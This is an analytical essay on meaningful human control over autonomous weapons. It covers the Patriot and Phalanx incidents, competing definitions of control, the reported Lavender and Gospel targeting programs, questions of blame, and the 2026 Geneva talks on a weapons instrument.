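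People have also died because Patriot failed to fire. In February 1991 a Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours, during which a rounding error had put its timing out by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place. Developers had written a fix, but they hadn't hurried to install it because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting. A console warning about the running time might have helped those soldiers, but more human control over firing wouldn't have.

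The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation, but it recommended more operator control because Iraq had fired few missiles and many allied aircraft were flying. It expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, when no single mode would suit both.

One compromise, letting the system fire by itself at missiles but requiring approval for aircraft, is safe only if the test for automatic fire is much stricter than the test for an ordinary alarm. In 2003 the software classified both allied aircraft as missiles, so under this rule the system would have fired on them without approval. A stricter test might require a second radar to confirm the track, and a flight path that no aircraft could follow. The operator would decide on anything that failed the test, even if that sometimes gave a real missile a few more seconds.

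## When human control of a weapon is meaningful

A rule that an operator must approve every shot at an aircraft does some good only if his approval can change what happens. The usual argument for such rules has three steps:

1. A person approves each attack.
2. Whoever approves an attack controls it.
3. If a person controls an attack, it will be lawful and somebody will be accountable for it.

Any of the three can be false. People who write about "meaningful human control" mostly try to work out what must be added to make all three true.

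### From approval to accountability

Whether the first step holds depends on what counts as one attack. A Phalanx crew switches the gun on once, and it may then fire at several missiles. A commander can sign an order to destroy vehicles that nobody has found yet. In both cases a person has approved the use of force without approving each target.

Approving a target proposed by a machine gives a person control only if he could sensibly have refused. He needs time to examine the proposal, and information that doesn't come from the machine. He also needs the authority to say no, which a junior analyst may lack in practice if his superiors judge him by how many targets he approves. And he needs alternatives to striking now or dropping the target for good, such as watching a house until the family has left or asking for a smaller bomb.

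One rough measure of control is how often the approval step changes the outcome. If software proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and the analyst rejects only one of those ten, nine wrongful attacks go ahead with human approval. Armed forces could test this by adding the files of known civilians to a practice queue and counting how many the analysts reject.

The third step can fail even when people have full control. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. People chose the building and aimed the guns, and they could have stopped firing at any moment. The US military disciplined 16 of the people involved but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that the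 crew didn't know the building was a hospital.

### Four accounts of what control requires

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against the harm weapons cause, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013 by calling for meaningful human control over every individual attack. It proposed three requirements. The people planning and launching an attack must have adequate information about the area, the likely effects of the weapon and why an object has been suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive act. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 later added that pressing a button whenever a computer prompts the operator does not count as control.

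In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control, neither of which requires a person to approve each attack. They borrowed from a theory of free will in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is his own and responds to reasons. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. For example, a weapon should hold its fire if a school bus drives into the target area. Their tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold him responsible for the outcome.

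In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on all those that target people. The ICRC would allow others only against objects that are military by nature, only where no civilians are present, and with limits on the duration, area and scale of their use. Someone would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

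The US standard, set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is that weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the international talks in Geneva, the United States explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. It also distinguished judgement from control, arguing that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgement if he approved its recommendations by reflex.

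### Three cases

The table shows how the four accounts apply to a Phalanx in automatic mode, a loitering munition that picks its own target, and an analyst who approves machine-suggested targets in a few seconds each. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into the target. Israel's Harpy, for example, looks for the signals of air defence radars.

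| | Phalanx on automatic | Loitering munition | Analyst with seconds per target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Passes if switching it on counts as starting the attack | Fails unless the person launching it knows what is in the area | Fails for lack of information |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes if the crew keeps friendly aircraft out of range | Fails where it can't respond to civilians near the target | Fails on tracking; tracing may lead to a senior officer |
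| ICRC | Passes | Passes only against military objects, briefly and in a small area without civilians | Limits don't apply, because the software doesn't fire |
| United States | Passes | Can pass after senior officials review it | Directive doesn't cover the software, but there is little judgement |

The Phalanx does well because its job is so narrow. It fires at fast objects approaching one ship, for a short time, and the crew knows roughly what else is nearby. It can't recognise a friend by itself, however. In 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, after an officer gave the order to fire too early. (Both crew members ejected safely.)

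Whether a commander has meaningful control of the loitering munition depends mostly on how long it flies. At 150 km/h, with a sensor that covers 5 kilometres on either side, it searches 3,000 square kilometres in two hours. If every 1,000 square kilometres contains one civilian radar that it could mistake for its target, it will pass three of them. In six minutes it searches 150 square kilometres and will pass such a radar on about one flight in seven. The commander can also check an area of that size beforehand. The ICRC's limits therefore give him the information Article 36 wants him to have, and he can apply them without understanding the software.

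The analyst is the only one of the three who approves every target, yet he does worst on the two accounts that clearly apply to him, which is a good reason not to treat approval as the test of meaningful control. The American standard is the hardest to fail, since "appropriate" rules out very little until somebody says what is appropriate in a given case. The tracking condition is too easy to fail, because no existing weapon responds to every morally relevant fact, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how many it may miss.

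### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known reports of such rapid approvals come from Gaza. In November 2023 and April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described two programs that the Israeli military had used to select targets. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Officers then decide whether to attack, and aircraft or artillery carry out the strike.

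Yuval Abraham based the April article on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that it had been wrong about 10 per cent of the time in a check of several hundred names. According to the article, the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and called himself "a stamp of approval". Sources also said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that commanders kept demanding more targets.

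The Israeli military denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the program was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It also said its rules require analysts to verify each target independently and officers to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It has been more open about the Gospel, which it described on its website in 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly for a human analyst to review. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that a machine used in the 2021 war had produced 100 targets a day, while analysts had previously found 50 a year. The military attacked about half of the 100.

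The two versions are partly compatible, since a database can rank people by how closely they resemble known militants, and officers can ignore a rule that tells them to check. Nobody outside the military has examined the software or the approval records, so the reported figures remain the claims of six anonymous witnesses, though they agreed on a good deal.

If they were right, the check on Lavender was nearly useless. An error rate of 10 per cent on 37,000 names means 3,700 people wrongly listed. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a policeman or a man with the same name as a militant. The shortage of time was also a choice. A crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but analysts could have taken longer over a list of names. At half an hour each, 100 analysts working eight hours a day could have examined all 37,000 in about 23 days.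 Some targets would have moved in the meantime, which is a military disadvantage, but a far less serious one than losing a ship.

American forces have since used similar software on a large scale. They hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting. ARI notes that AI-assisted operations there have also produced documented targeting errors. Because targeting software doesn't fire weapons itself, it largely falls outside the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The UN held a separate, informal exchange on military AI in June 2026 that covered targeting and decision-making tools, but the United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

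### Who takes the blame

An officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds is still on record as having approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in his position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

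One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The operators drew much of the early blame for misreading the state of the reactor. But a light on their panel showed only that a valve had been signalled to close, and the valve was stuck open. The Uber case also fits, since a court sentenced the test driver and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is, and there are counterexamples, such as the *Vincennes* case, in which the US Navy disciplined nobody.

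A rule that requires human approval can make the approver a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for outcomes they had little control over. In the strikes that Abraham describes, the officers who set the time per target, the acceptable error rate and the permitted number of civilian deaths had far more influence than the analyst who gave the approval.

Removing the human operator may make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, there may be nobody whom it is fair to punish. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing a machine is pointless. A criminal conviction would also be difficult because it usually requires that someone intended the harm or knew about the risk. The state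 would still be responsible under international law and might owe compensation, but states rarely pay willingly.

Sparrow's argument is weaker when the commander knew the error rate. If he was told that one name in ten was wrong and he allowed 20 seconds to check each name, he made a decision with foreseeable results, and a military could require him to sign for it. The results can also be traced to him under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. The analyst could then remain as a check, accountable for what he could have noticed in the time he had. This doesn't settle who is responsible for a failure that nobody foresaw, such as software behaving differently in a new place. In that case, one can only ask whether someone should have tested it first.

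### The case for giving machines more to decide

People in combat are frightened, tired and angry, and some of them commit atrocities. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait until a suspect fires before it fires back. It can also combine data from more sensors than a person can, and record what it did. On the *Vincennes*, the ship's data were more accurate than the crew's account of them. The United States and Russia have both said at the Geneva talks that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians.

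ARI wants limits on autonomy but regards lost communications as the strongest military argument for autonomy. An enemy can disable a remotely piloted drone by jamming its radio link, while an autonomous drone keeps operating. But nobody can then recall the autonomous drone if the situation changes, so ARI concludes that the same facts support arguments both for and against autonomy.

Some drones let pilots keep part of their control despite radio jamming. A pilot can pick a particular vehicle and let the drone steer itself for the last few seconds after the link fails, so the pilot still chooses the target. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, though the cable limits their range and can snag.

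Arkin's claim is about what machines could do, and testing is needed to find out whether it is true of a given weapon. ARI points out that older systems such as Patriot follow explicit rules that engineers can trace. ARI also says that newer software learns from examples and can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions, which is why Maven needed new images for Ukraine. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target in 5 per cent of strikes, and a machine does so in 2 per cent of strikes where conditions resemble its training and 15 per cent where they don't. The machine is safer only if less than about 23 per cent of its strikes happen in unfamiliar conditions, and its owner may not know that share until afterwards.

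A lower error rate can also come with more deaths. If soldiers carry out 1,000 strikes, the 5 per cent rate gives 50 mistakes. If machines make strikes so easy that an army carries out 3,000, the 2 per cent rate gives 60. Defenders of autonomy can correctly reply that this is an objection to fighting more, and that a commander who needs 1,000 strikes should still use the safer weapon. But Kochavi's figures suggest that commanders who can get more targets will take them.

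Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a decision to kill should come from someone who understands what a life is worth. But a soldier who fires artillery at a map reference doesn't consider his victims as individuals either, so Heyns's argument, if sound, may also condemn a good deal of ordinary warfare. The argument is most persuasive against autonomous weapons designed to target people, which the ICRC wants to ban.

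### The experts' report of September 2026

The main forum for these disputes is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted its report by consensus in September 2026, but the text is not binding.

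The group first had to define the weapons it was discussing. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described them as weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On the last day the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how the group understood the final version. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the description applies to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon sent against a "specific group of targets" can fall outside the description, but only if the people planning or carrying out the attack picked that group themselves, for example a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system chooses targets within it, the description covers the weapon. It would therefore include a munition sent to look for any radar in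 an area and, apparently, a Phalanx in automatic mode.

The report also requires "control and human judgment" in the use of these weapons, so that their use complies with the law of armed conflict. Delegates interpreted the phrase differently. Italy noted that people can exercise control directly or indirectly, which would cover limits set before launch. Turkey recorded its view that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States had objected during the talks to a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", arguing that it was new, that the law did not require it, and that states understood such terms differently. The objection has some force, since any of the four accounts above could be what the phrase means.

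To reach consensus, the group cut several passages that would have made its text more definite. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records the complaints. Brazil said that the final draft left out references to reliability, predictability and traceability that had been in every earlier draft. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to keep an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission limits. France later said that the missing elements included restrictions on systems that alter their own mission limits. A commander who relies on a small search area needs that restriction, because the area gives no protection if the weapon can enlarge it.

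### What the states want

Russia told the same meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions or bans. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. The United States praised the report and asked for several more years of detailed work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

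Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and the Philippines were among the states asking for a mandate to negotiate. Many of them want a binding protocol that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 supported that position a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The ICRC wants a binding instrument in line with its 2021 position. Singapore also hopes for binding rules but warned that a premature treaty would have little effect if the states with the most capable weapons did not join.

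The treaty's Review Conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and finished early on the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is sympathetic to a treaty, describes how the drafts changed on the last night. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president confirmed that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate".

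Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats quoted in The Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept.

Under the mandate the conference agreed, the experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend its legal form, Anews reports. It may or may not become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to binding rules was still open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block a protocol in 2028, as Russia blocked the word "negotiate".

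Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention's consensus process. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single state has a veto. States banned cluster munitions in 2008 by leaving the consensus process and writing a separate treaty. Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and Lithuania withdrew in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way would bind only the states that chose to sign, but it could specify what "control and human judgment" requires without Russia's consent.
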